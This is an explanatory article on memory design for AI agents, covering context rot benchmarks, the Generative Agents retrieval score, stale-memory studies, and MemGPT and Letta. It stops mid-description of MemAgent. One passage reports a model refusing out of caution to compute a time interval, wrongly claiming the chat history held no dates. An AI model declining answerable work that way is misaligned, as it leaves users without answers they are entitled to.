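# How AI agents use external memory, anchors and triage to work within limited knowledge, memory and attention

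## What an agent runs short of, and four ways to compensate

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model receives text, chooses an action such as opening a file or searching the web, sees the result and chooses again, until the task ends. The software that runs this loop, called the harness, supplies the tools, carries out the actions and determines what text the model sees at each step. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

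The harness matters this much because the model itself carries nothing over from one step to the next. Anything it should take into account has to stand in the text that it receives at that step. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the loop as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the model π picks an action a using the new input x, the current goals g and what the function R reads from the memory M. The function U then produces the memory for the next step from the old memory, the input, the action, the observed result o and any score r. In a well-designed system, U not only adds entries but also merges duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes entries. Du points out that the agent's decisions determine what goes into memory and the memory shapes later decisions, so one bad entry can do damage for many steps.

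### Knowledge, room and attention

A model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, stop changing when training ends. They lack later events and most of what an agent needs for a particular job, such as how a company lays out its code or what a user asked for last week. The gaps in general knowledge can also be large. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. It answered 56.1% correctly from its weights alone and 88.3% when given the one Wikipedia passage that held the answer.

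The text supplied to a model must fit in its context window, the largest amount of text that the model can take into account in one step. Engineers measure the window in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a window of 4,000 tokens, and some models now accept a million. An agent can still fill such a window, because every command, error message and opened file adds to its history. A large window also doesn't replace memory. Chen and colleagues distinguish the length of text that a model accepts, the number of steps that a task needs, and the persistence of information in the system. If each session starts blank, even a model with a huge window has no record of yesterday's work. A harness can also keep a long task going with a small window by repeatedly shortening the record.

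A model uses attention to draw on the text in its window. For each token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and because the weights add up to one, more weight on some tokens leaves less for the rest. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of weights to compute, so longer inputs take more time and cost more.

Du attributes lapses on long inputs to this spreading of weight. The arithmetic alone doesn't prove that explanation. A model can in principle put nearly all its weight on the one relevant token, wherever it appears, and experiments are needed to find out whether models do so.

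### How unevenly models use their input

Liu and colleagues varied the position of the answer and the length of the prompt separately. Each prompt held 10, 20 or 30 short passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and the researchers moved that passage from the beginning towards the end. Accuracy was high when the passage came first or last and lower in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy dropped by more than 20% in some settings. At its worst, with 20 or 30 passages, it fell below 56.1%, the model's accuracy with no passages at all. A version of the same model with a context window four times as large performed almost identically on inputs that fitted in both windows.

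This result is now dated, and the U shape has not proved general. *HELMET* (2024), a test suite with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models tended to favour the most recent text, and that on long inputs they often did better with facts in the middle than at the start.

The wider problem is called context rot, in which a model's accuracy declines as its input grows, even when the needed information is present. Chroma, a company that builds retrieval software, tested 18 models for *Context Rot* (2025). In one experiment, the researchers kept a question and its answer sentence fixed and added only irrelevant text. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the answer was less similar in meaning to the question. Moving the answer sentence among 11 positions made no notable difference. Adding sentences that nearly matched the answer also lowered accuracy. When the question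 was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one sentence about a college professor's advice lowered accuracy, and four such sentences lowered it further.

Chroma's most practical comparison used 306 questions about earlier conversations. The models received either the whole chat history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All did markedly better on the short version. Some of the gap reflects caution. For instance, instead of calculating the time between two events, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the chat history gave no dates, although it did. Chroma has a commercial interest in shorter inputs, but it published its code. It does not explain why the models did worse with longer inputs.

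Measurements from 2026 show that much of the effect persists in models with far larger windows, though very unequally across tasks. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6's overall score, an average across input lengths, was 77.10 for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and 70.55 for lengths up to a million. This relative loss of 8.5% was the smallest of any model. At individual lengths, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost 5 to 15 points between 128,000 tokens and a million. The average relative loss across all 26 models was 24.3%, but that figure also includes failures on text that some models never received, because the researchers cut the middle out of any input that exceeded a model's window.

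Performance also differs sharply between tasks, which the overall score doesn't show. On a test of retrieving particular items from among eight similar ones in a long conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 84.96 to 49.67 when the range extended to a million tokens. It still scored 98.32 on learning a classification from labelled examples.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of 512,000 tokens. These models had almost reached the maximum score on recall questions, whose answers are stated somewhere in the text. *LEAPS* then set tasks that require following a long series of changes to find the answer. In one, a large-scale shell game, the model is given 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and a long list of swaps, and must say where the balls on one table ended up. On this task and two similar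 ones, about piles of coins and orders in a market, the models often did no better than a trivial guess, and sometimes worse.

A person with pen and paper can solve the cup game without error. The researchers told the models not to use code, because they wanted to measure unaided ability, and allowed them a limited amount of written reasoning. An agent need not work under those conditions and could keep a table of current positions, updating it after each swap. The table would stay the same size however long the list of swaps became.

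A task's difficulty depends on more than its length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading commercial models did well on several basic tasks, most of them 128,000 tokens long, but their scores fell sharply as the researchers made the tasks harder. Models also differ in how much their performance declines as the input gets longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The scores of three older Llama models from Meta fell by more than 25 percentage points, while one model's score did not fall at all.

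These tests suggest that a strong model from mid-2026 can usually find a distinctive fact in half a million tokens. It is much less reliable at choosing among near duplicates or working out the current state from a long list of changes. An agent's history is full of near duplicates and changes, such as five versions of one file, a test that failed and later passed, or a plan that the user has since revised.

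### Simon on limited attention

Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, studied the human form of this problem. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he replaced the all-knowing decision-maker of economic theory with one who has limited knowledge and limited capacity to calculate, and who settles for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. He later called this bounded rationality. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), he observed that information uses up its recipients' attention, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. He argued that a computer or a new department therefore reduces the demand on the rest of an organisation's attention only if it takes in more information than it passes on.

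### External memory, anchors, triage and compaction

Designers of agents have four main ways to compensate, and most systems combine several.

External memory is information stored outside the context window, in files, databases or notes, where the agent can write it and read it back. A doctor uses patient records in the same way, opening the right folder instead of memorizing every history. The agent's equivalent of opening the folder is retrieval, which means picking items from external memory and placing them in the context window. Some designs manage this much as an operating system manages paging, the movement of data between fast memory and disk. External memory helps with missing knowledge and lack of room if retrieval finds the right item. In Du's example, a user asks why something crashed. The useful record is a log from two sessions ago, and a search for the sentence most similar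 to the question may well miss it.

An anchor is text that the harness keeps permanently in the window, or puts back at intervals, to keep the agent to a goal, plan or rule. It works like a note on a kitchen door saying that a guest has a nut allergy. The cook has already heard about the allergy, but the note reminds him when he starts on the dessert. An early experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that repetition can help. They gave the larger version of GPT-3.5-Turbo a list of 300 pairs of random codes and asked for the partner of one code. When the request came only after the list, accuracy fell to 45.6% with the pair in the worst position, but it was perfect when the request came both before and after. The same repetition barely helped on questions about Wikipedia passages, so an anchor does not guarantee that a model will use the rest of its input well. An anchor also takes up room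 in the window for as long as it stays there.

Triage means ranking memories or tasks when an agent can't handle them all, so that it loads, keeps or does some first and drops or postpones others. The word comes from medicine, where an emergency nurse sends a patient with chest pain ahead of one with a sprained ankle. Triage is useful to an agent because extra material often helps little. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from 20 to 50, accuracy rose by only about 1.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% for Claude-1.3. The ranking can follow a fixed rule, such as "take the ten most similar records", or the model can choose. A fixed rule is easy to check but doesn't adapt to circumstances. Letting the model choose relies on its judgement, which its limited attention can already impair.

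Compaction replaces a long working history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model, so that the agent can continue. Details can be lost, just as the minutes of a meeting record the decisions but may leave out why a colleague objected to one of them. Repeated compaction adds to the risk. Du describes a drift in which each new summary drops details that came up rarely, and controlled tests have since measured such losses. A standing rule, which is an instruction that holds for the whole task, is especially likely to be lost because a user may state it only once. Du gives the example of an order never to touch a company's live database.

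### A worked token budget

An agent on a long task may have to compact every few dozen steps. Suppose its window holds 200,000 tokens, its instructions take up 10,000, and each step adds 4,000 tokens of commands, results and reasoning. The remaining 190,000 tokens have room for 47 steps, so the agent has to compact before the 48th.

The harness now compacts the history into a summary of 10,000 tokens. The instructions and summary together take up 20,000 tokens, which leaves 180,000, enough for 45 steps before the next compaction. If every later summary is the same length, every later stretch also lasts 45 steps. A task of 500 steps has 453 left after the first stretch. Ten stretches of 45 steps cover 450 of them, and the last three steps need an eleventh stretch. Each of these stretches follows a compaction, so the agent compacts 11 times.

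The example slightly overstates how many steps fit in each stretch, because after 47 steps only 2,000 tokens remain, too few to write a 10,000-token summary in the same window. If the harness reserves 10,000 tokens for the summary, the first stretch shrinks to 45 steps and the later ones to 42, but the total is still 11.

A detail from the first stretch therefore has to survive 11 rewritings to reach the end of the task. If each rewriting had an independent 95% chance of preserving it, the detail would reach the end about 57% of the time. The real chance depends on the detail and the model that writes the summary.

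Cost builds up too. If the harness resends the whole text at every step, the model processes 10,000 tokens at step 1 and 194,000 at step 47. That totals about 4.8 million tokens for 47 steps that produced 188,000 tokens of new text. Providers can lower the bill by reusing earlier computation.

With a window of a million tokens, the same task would need two compactions instead of 11. But the agent would then take most of its steps with more than 128,000 tokens in context, and Huang and colleagues found that even the strongest models lose accuracy in that range.

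## Generative Agents: ranking memories by recency, importance and relevance

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled a small game town called Smallville with 25 simulated people, each with its own external memory, and ran it for two game days. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote what each character planned, did and said, and the game software turned that text into movement on a map. Each character's first memories came from a one-paragraph description of it, split into separate statements.

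From then on, the harness added everything a character perceived to a log called the memory stream. Each entry is a plain sentence, such as "The refrigerator is empty", with the times it was created and last retrieved. The stream soon grew too long for the model's context window. A summary of the whole stream would fit, but it produced bland answers. When the researchers asked Isabella, who works at the café, what she was passionate about, the model used a summary and answered with collaborations, cleanliness and organization. When it used a few well-chosen entries instead, it mentioned making people feel welcome and planning events such as a Valentine's Day party. Choosing those entries is a form of triage, and Park and colleagues used a formula to do it.

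### The retrieval score

When a character has to act or speak, the harness gives every entry in its stream a score:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ determine how much each part counts. The researchers set all three to 1.

A memory's recency score is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved it. The score falls to 0.89 after a day and to 0.5 after 138 hours, or nearly six days. Each retrieval resets h to zero, so an old memory keeps a high recency score as long as the agent keeps retrieving it.

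The model rates each entry's importance as a whole number from 1 to 10 when the harness creates it. In the prompt, 1 is purely mundane, like brushing teeth, and 10 is extremely poignant, like a break-up. The model gave 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. The scale measures emotional weight, not usefulness, so a door code that the character needs tomorrow would probably score low.

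Relevance is closeness in meaning to the current situation. The model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow. For an entry with embedding a and a situation with embedding b, relevance is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a conversation about a chemistry test, an entry about the teacher should score higher than one about breakfast.

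The three numbers have different ranges, so the harness rescales each to run from 0 to 1. It subtracts the lowest value among the entries and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. It then adds each entry's three rescaled numbers, ranks the entries by their totals and puts as many of the top ones into the prompt as fit.

### Three memories scored by hand

Suppose a neighbour asks a shopkeeper whether he is free on Saturday, and his stream holds only three entries. The numbers here are invented.

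| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Cosine | Scaled parts, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to drive a friend to hospital on Saturday | 200 | 0.367 | 9 | 0.80 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.000 |
| Chatted about Saturday's weather | 1 | 0.995 | 2 | 0.79 | 1 + 0.125 + 0.95 = 2.075 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 10 | 0.951 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.930 + 0 + 0 = 0.930 |

The chat about the weather has an importance of 2 on a range from 1 to 9, which scales to (2 − 1) / 8 = 0.125. Its cosine is 0.79 on a range from 0.60 to 0.80, which scales to 0.19 / 0.20 = 0.95. Its recency is the highest of the three entries and scales to 1, so its total is 2.075. The promise is the most important and most relevant entry, so it scores 1 on each, but its recency of 0.367 is the lowest and scales to 0, which gives a total of 2. If the prompt has room for one entry, it will include the chat and omit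 the promise, and the shopkeeper will say he is free.

Small changes to the weights reverse the order. An importance weight of 1.1 would be enough, and with a weight of 2, the promise scores 3.000 and the chat 2.200. Halving the recency weight instead gives the promise 2.000 and the chat 1.575.

Because of the rescaling, adding a memory can change how two others rank. If a fourth entry was last retrieved 1,000 hours ago and has middling importance and relevance, its recency of 0.007 becomes the new zero point, and the promise's scaled recency rises from 0 to 0.365. The promise then scores 2.365 and outranks the chat, although neither memory has changed. Rescaling also exaggerates small differences in age. In a two-day run, recency can't fall below about 0.79, but the entry that has gone longest without retrieval still gets a scaled recency of 0. Retrieval then widens the gap, because it resets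 the recency of the chosen memory while the recency of the other keeps falling.

### Reflection

With only a log of observations, the model did poorly on questions that call for generalization. When asked which acquaintance Klaus, a student, would choose to spend an hour with, it picked Wolfgang, his dorm neighbour. Klaus had met Wolfgang most often, but only in passing.

Reflection adds conclusions to the stream. The harness adds up the importance scores of the latest events and starts a round of reflection when the sum exceeds 150, which happened two or three times a day. The model receives the 100 most recent entries and names the three most salient high-level questions that those entries can answer, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about. The harness searches the stream with each question and collects the matching entries, including earlier reflections. The model then draws five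 insights from the collected entries and lists the ones that support each insight.

One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The harness stores each such insight as a new entry with links to its evidence, and ranks it for retrieval alongside all other entries. Later reflections can build on these insights and so become more abstract. With reflections in the memory stream, the model chose Maria for Klaus because she also puts effort into research.

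Agents also store their plans in the memory stream. Without a plan, the model had Klaus eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1:00.

### The ablation study

Park and colleagues ran an ablation study, which removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. After the two days, they interviewed the characters, with five questions each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflection. The full system and three versions without access to some or all types of memory entry answered the questions. For a human comparison, paid online workers watched a replay of a character's life, read its memory stream and answered in its voice. A hundred evaluators then ranked the five sets of answers by how believable they were, and the researchers converted the ranks into ratings with TrueSkill, a system made for rating video game players.

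| Condition | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections and plans | 25.64 |
| Human workers | 22.95 |
| Without observations, reflections and plans | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the human workers and the version without any memory. The workers set a low standard, and the researchers did not present them as the best that people can do. Every version answered from memories that the full system had gathered, so the measured differences are probably too small. The study supports storing observations, plans and reflections, though a believable answer can still be false. It does not test the retrieval score, because no version left out recency, importance or relevance.

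The characters did remember enough to coordinate. The researchers gave Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and within two days 12 other characters had heard of it and five came. Three of the seven who stayed away had other commitments, and the other four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

The harness also sometimes failed to retrieve relevant memories. Rajiv said that he hadn't been following the local election closely, even though he had heard that Sam was running. For Tom, the harness retrieved his plan to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but not the entry in which he learned of the party, so he remembered the plan but doubted that the party was happening.

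Other answers added unsupported details to real memories. Isabella correctly said that Sam was a candidate but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a detail about the 18th-century economist that came from the model's training. Complete invention was rare. Of 453 answers about whether one character knew another, 1.3% were false.

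Some problems grew as the characters accumulated memories. As they learned of more places, some began having lunch at the bar. Isabella rarely turned down other characters' ideas for the party, and over time she adopted their interests. The researchers suspect that the model's training had made it too cooperative.

### Whether ranking is still needed

Newer models can often do without a ranked memory if the whole history fits in the context window. *MemoryTax* (2026) compared several memory systems on questions about a chat history of 19 sessions. GPT-4o-mini answered 78% correctly with a memory system called Mem0 and 74% with the whole history. GPT-6 Luna did better with the whole history, scoring 92% against 80% with Mem0. It scored 82% with BM25, an old formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% with either Mem0 or the whole history.

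Mem0 was also expensive to set up. With Claude Opus 5.5, building the memory cost $25.88, while answering all the test questions by loading the whole history cost $17.84. Each question then costs less with Mem0, but it would take 596 questions to recover the setup cost, and the test has 152. However, an agent that works for months will accumulate more history than any context window can hold, so it will need a way to choose what to load.

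### When stored facts change

Smallville's stream is append-only, so the harness adds entries but never removes them. After a shopping trip, "The refrigerator is empty" stays in the stream beside a newer entry about a full refrigerator. The older entry is now a stale memory, a stored statement that was true when written but no longer is. Both entries are about equally relevant to a question about dinner, and the score doesn't depend on whether an entry is still true. Recency favours the newer entry only until the agent retrieves the older one, because retrieving an entry resets its recency.

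Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, measured how much harm such entries can do. In their main test, which they ran with 50 random seeds, a program chooses a tool for each of 160 tasks and can draw on a memory of what worked before. At some point the correct choice changes without notice. Append-only memory did well while the old choice remained correct, but after the full reversal it succeeded on only 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% without any memory. The researchers' own system, TEPA, succeeded on 95.0%.

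TEPA files each entry under a key that states what the entry is about, such as the tool for a certain type of file. It counts the later outcomes that support the entry (s) and those that contradict it (f), and estimates the chance that the entry still holds as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA revokes the entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three outcomes. An entry with 20 confirmations would need 49 contradictions to bring q below 0.3, so the recent success rate matters more for well-established entries. Revoked entries move to an archive, which people can inspect but ordinary retrieval skips.

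The figures of 21% and 31% are weak evidence of how a language model would behave, because a fixed program made the decisions. Zhou and colleagues chose it to keep the randomness of a model's answers out of the comparison. Their test with real files also used a fixed program and gave nearly the same result. A test on users' changing preferences used one too, and there append-only memory fell to 13.8% after the reversal, against 83.7% without memory. Over the whole test, a version of TEPA that tries out new entries before adopting them reached 91.0%, no better than having no memory.

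The researchers did use a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, for 300 questions about facts that later statements had replaced. Append-only memory scored 58.3%, and a memory that favoured recent entries scored 51.0%. TEPA scored 89.0%, as did a simple rule that overwrites the old value with the new one. Overwriting is enough when the new fact is stated plainly. TEPA scored only 4.0% on questions that require combining several facts, and 0% on the longest version of the test.

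*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that when retrieval returned an old and a new value together, without dates or sources, language-model agents averaged the two, asked for clarification, or picked the old one. An outdated entry can also do harm when it is the only value retrieved. *Magnolia* (2026) describes a chemistry agent that looks up a project's conventions in its memory. One entry contained an outdated setting, and the agent reproduced it in run after run until the researchers corrected the entry.

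### Errors copied from past episodes

Many agents store records of whole tasks and retrieve them as examples when a similar task comes up. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents tend to follow these examples, including their mistakes, so an error in one record spreads to similar tasks. Some records also look similar to the new task but make poor examples.

The remedy in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* is to delete redundant records based on how often the agent has recently retrieved them, and poor or outdated ones based on how well they served as examples. Smallville's score ignores results, so a memory that misleads the agent at every retrieval still gets the highest recency score.

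Removing the faulty record may not remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that store rules and summaries inferred from their own runs, much as Smallville's characters store reflections. A wrong rule shapes the next run, from which the agent infers the same rule again. Their alternative stores only what the agent did and how it turned out, and works out fresh guidance for each task. It had the highest overall success rate on new tasks among the memory designs compared, and used the fewest model calls on average. Reflection made Smallville's characters more believable, but this result favours keeping the raw log and drawing conclusions only when needed if the aim is to get tasks right.

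Labelling doubtful entries helps only if the labels are informative. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent repeatedly retrieved some records, answered a question and added its answer to the store. Unlike in memory poisoning, no outsider had planted any errors, but errors still circulated. Marking the entries the agent had written didn't help, because its answers were as accurate as the records it had read allowed.

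### Overwriting, marking and forgetting

*When Does Memory Help?* recommends overwriting for facts that have a single current value, such as an address or a schedule. Overwriting is a poor way to record failures, however. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents with append-only memory to agents that rewrite their memory as they go. When the rewriting agents received an error message, only 25.6% of runs still had it in memory after two steps, and 0.8% after five. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for the append-only agents.

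If the new value is wrong, overwriting also destroys the correct one, as *MoM* (2026) points out. Marking the old value as replaced, as TEPA does, keeps it recoverable, but this works only if the system uses the marks. *StaleBench* (2026) found that Graphiti, a memory system that records which facts have been replaced, ignores those records when it retrieves. Between two releases, Mem0 had lost its step for settling contradictions.

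An update also has to reach the right entry. *StaleBench* tested ERASE, a system that retrieves the five stored entries closest to a new statement and lets a model rewrite or delete them. When GLM-4.6 did the editing, a reader model answered 98.0% of questions correctly from the resulting store. The score dropped to 81.3% when new statements used a short form of a name, because the search often missed the entry under the full name and left the stale fact in place. When a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, did the editing, ERASE also altered facts that the new statement didn't mention.

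An audit in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found similar problems in the memory stores of two personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis. After a user revised something, Hermes still held the outdated value in 27–47% of cases. Both assistants also stored proposals that the user had never accepted, and 86–100% of those entries presented the proposal as a confirmed fact. Anthropic and OpenAI now run background passes that review and rewrite an agent's memories between sessions, according to *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026), an essay sponsored by a seller of agent memory.

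Forgetting can also be gradual. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes MemoryBank, in which memories weaken with time, and VerMem, which withdraws entries but keeps their history. The survey advises designers to first identify whether the problem is outdated knowledge, distraction during retrieval or the cost of storage. A memory's age doesn't reliably show whether it is still true, since a nut allergy lasts for decades and a meeting room can change within the hour. Du describes agents that discard memories by fixed rules, such as an expiry date, by the model's own choice when prompted, as in MemGPT, or by what they have learned through costly training.

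An agent could also check an entry before relying on it. Each check uses up an action that could have gone to the task, so *ERRAND* (2026) triages the entries and skips those that are almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), models left to choose their own limited checks chose badly, and often obeyed an inherited restriction that a newer record had withdrawn. A rule that directed their checks to the right memory restored accurate decisions.

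Researchers have studied discarding stored information much less than collecting it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 works on agents that carry information from one session to the next, with several labels allowed per work. Of these, 269 cover retrieval, 200 cover writing to memory, 66 cover forgetting, and only 27 cover rollback, which means undoing the decisions that a bad entry led to. The survey doesn't include every work in the field, but Ding and colleagues searched especially hard for work on deletion and rollback, so the imbalance is unlikely to come from neglecting those topics. None of the 435 works reports how often an agent recovered after its memory had been corrupted, or what resources the recovery took.

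## MemGPT: moving text between the context window and outside storage

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lets the model choose which memories to use, whereas in Smallville a formula made that choice. The agent searches its own records, writes notes to itself and edits part of the text in its context window.

The design copies paging, which operating systems use to run programs that need more memory than the computer has. When a program tries to access a block of data, or page, that is on disk and not in main memory, the operating system detects this as a page fault and fetches the page. MemGPT treats the context window as main memory and databases outside it as the disk.

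### The window and the two stores

The window has three parts. The first is the system instructions, which describe the memory stores and list the functions for using them. The model can't change these instructions. The second is the working context, a fixed-size block of notes about the user and the character that the agent plays. These notes serve as an anchor, which the model can edit only by calling a function. The third is a queue that starts with a summary of older messages, followed by recent messages, the agent's function calls and their results, and warnings from the harness.

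MemGPT has two databases outside the context window. The harness saves each message in full to recall storage as it arrives. Archival storage holds texts of any length, such as documents a user uploads or notes from the model that don't fit in the window.

When the text fills a set share of the context window, for instance 70%, the harness warns the model that it will soon remove messages. The model can then copy important facts to its working notes or to archival storage. At a second threshold, for instance 100%, the harness removes the oldest messages, perhaps half a window's worth, and generates a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. This is compaction, except that the original messages remain in recall storage.

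The model does everything by writing function calls. The harness checks each call, runs it and adds the result to the queue. It also adds error messages, for example when the model tries to add to notes that are already full. It returns long search results one page at a time so that they don't fill the context window. The model can add a flag to a call to run again as soon as the result arrives, which lets it make several searches before it replies. Without the flag, it stops until the next event, such as a user's message or a timer.

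### One fact from storage to recall

Suppose the window holds 8,192 tokens, as GPT-4's did in 2023. The instructions and notes take up 1,000 tokens and each message 50, roughly the averages Packer and colleagues assumed. In message 20, a user mentions that her neighbour Ilse has her spare key. The harness puts the message in the queue and saves a copy in recall storage.

The warning comes after message 95, when the text passes 5,734 tokens. If the model writes "Ilse has the spare key" in its notes, the fact stays in the context window. Suppose it saves the user's job and birthday instead. After message 144 the window is full, and the harness removes the oldest 82 messages, including message 20. The new summary mentions household matters but not Ilse.

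In message 300, the user writes that she has locked herself out and asks who has her key. The answer isn't in the context window, so the model searches recall storage for "spare key". The harness finds message 20 and adds it to the end of the queue, and the model replies that Ilse has the key. If the user later gives the key to her brother, the model can correct its notes, but message 20 stays in recall storage, and a later search may return its outdated information.

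### The tests of 2023

Packer and colleagues first tested recall in conversation, using chats in which two people played fixed characters over five sessions of about a dozen messages each. One model wrote questions about things said in those sessions, and another judged the answers.

| Model | With a summary of the sessions | With MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
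| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

The test conditions favoured MemGPT. At 50 tokens a message, five sessions come to about 3,000 tokens, which would have fitted into GPT-4's context window. The test shows that searching a full record beats reading a lossy summary, but it doesn't show whether searching beats reading the full record. The models with a summary also had to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked information, while the MemGPT agent was told to make its best guess.

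The document test used 50 questions and a database of Wikipedia articles. A model on its own could use only the search results that fitted in its window, and the right article often came after the first dozen. MemGPT could keep fetching more pages of results, so the size of the window didn't limit how many it could read, but it often stopped before reaching the end. It did much worse with GPT-3.5, which was poor at calling functions.

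An artificial task showed more clearly what repeated lookups can do. The model received 140 pairs of random codes and had to find the partner of one code. That partner could be the first half of another pair, so the model had to follow a chain of up to four further links. GPT-3.5 scored zero with one further link, and GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo reached zero by three. MemGPT with GPT-4 was equally accurate at every length because it looked up one code at a time. MemGPT with GPT-4 Turbo began to fail at two links because it made too few lookups, even though GPT-4 Turbo was the stronger model when used alone.

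### Knowing when to search

When a program requests an address whose page isn't in memory, the computer detects this and raises a page fault. MemGPT has no equivalent. The language model continues from whatever text is in its window, and nothing alerts it to a relevant message in the database. MemGPT evicts text automatically but retrieves it only if the model requests it. Du calls the resulting failure "memory blindness", in which the agent has no indication that a crucial fact is in storage.

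The question about the spare key was an easy case because it was obvious that information was missing. Suppose the user had also said in message 30 that she no longer eats meat, and now asks for a dinner recipe for six guests. The request looks complete, so the model can write a good recipe for roast lamb without searching, and no error message will appear.

Searching before every reply would catch some of these lapses, if the search terms matched the old message. It would also take time and fill the window with mostly useless results. Longer working notes would leave less room for the conversation. Du adds that developers need detailed logs of memory operations to diagnose such failures, and that few systems keep them.

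Current products still use a version of MemGPT's warning. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of the field, describes how the agent software OpenClaw can prompt the model to save important information to files before compaction, so the agent doesn't depend on the summary alone. The prompt helps only with facts the model recognises as important at the time.

### Letta and the disputed benchmarks

MemGPT later became the Letta platform, as *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) notes, and the team that built it now works at a company also called Letta. The platform still uses editable notes, now called "memory blocks". In August 2025, however, the company published evidence that an agent may not need a specialised memory store.

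*Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (Letta, 2025) tested an agent running GPT-4o mini on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long, AI-generated conversations between two fictional speakers. The agent could search files containing the conversations by meaning or by exact wording. It scored 74.0%. Letta's competitor Mem0 had reported 68.5% for the best version of its own memory system.

Letta's explanation is that models use file tools well because they have had a lot of practice with files, especially in training on coding tasks. An agent can also reword a search and try again. For example, an agent asked how someone called Calvin stays motivated when faced with setbacks can search for "Calvin motivation setbacks" instead of the full question.

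This result comes from a vendor, and Letta's platform automatically computes embeddings for the files, so the agent had similarity search, as it would with a memory database. Letta also compared its own run with a published score instead of running Mem0's system itself. More important, a rule in the harness made the agent begin every task with a search. The agent never had to detect that it was missing information, so the test doesn't measure MemGPT's main weakness.

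Mem0 and Letta disagree even about which tests took place. Mem0 published a LoCoMo score for MemGPT. Letta replied that its own researchers could not find a way to load the LoCoMo conversations into MemGPT without substantially changing the code, and that Mem0 had not answered requests to explain how it got its numbers.

LoCoMo's conversations are also short by current standards, so a memory system mainly saves money on them. According to Memori Labs, which sells another memory system, answering from the full conversation takes about 26,000 tokens on average and gives the top score that memory systems try to reach. Memori Labs claims to beat Mem0 and two other products while adding 1,294 tokens per question, about 5% of the full text.

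Mem0 also criticizes memory benchmarks. Some let a system insert 50,000 tokens of memory into every prompt, which Mem0 considers unrealistic, and those that test only retrieval don't show whether a system replaces stale memories or keeps one user's data out of replies to another. Letta prefers to compare models using the same tools, but its ranking does this only within Letta's own framework. Each company sells a product that the tests rank, so their scores are weak grounds for choosing between them.

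### MemAgent: a memory that the model overwrites

MemGPT manages its memory with handwritten instructions and thresholds. A model can instead learn to manage memory through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task many times and training makes the behaviour in its more successful attempts more likely. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this method to teach a model what to keep while reading a long document.

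The harness cuts the document into chunks of 5,000 tokens. At each step, the model receives the question, one chunk and a memory of up to 1,024 tokens. It then writes a new memory to replace the old one. After the last chunk, it answers from the question and the memory alone. Every step fits in a window of about 8,000 tokens, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the document. A document of 3.5 million tokens takes 700 updates.

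The reward depends only on the final answer. A program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and the training calculates how much better or worse each attempt did than the average:

advantage = reward − average reward of the 16 attempts

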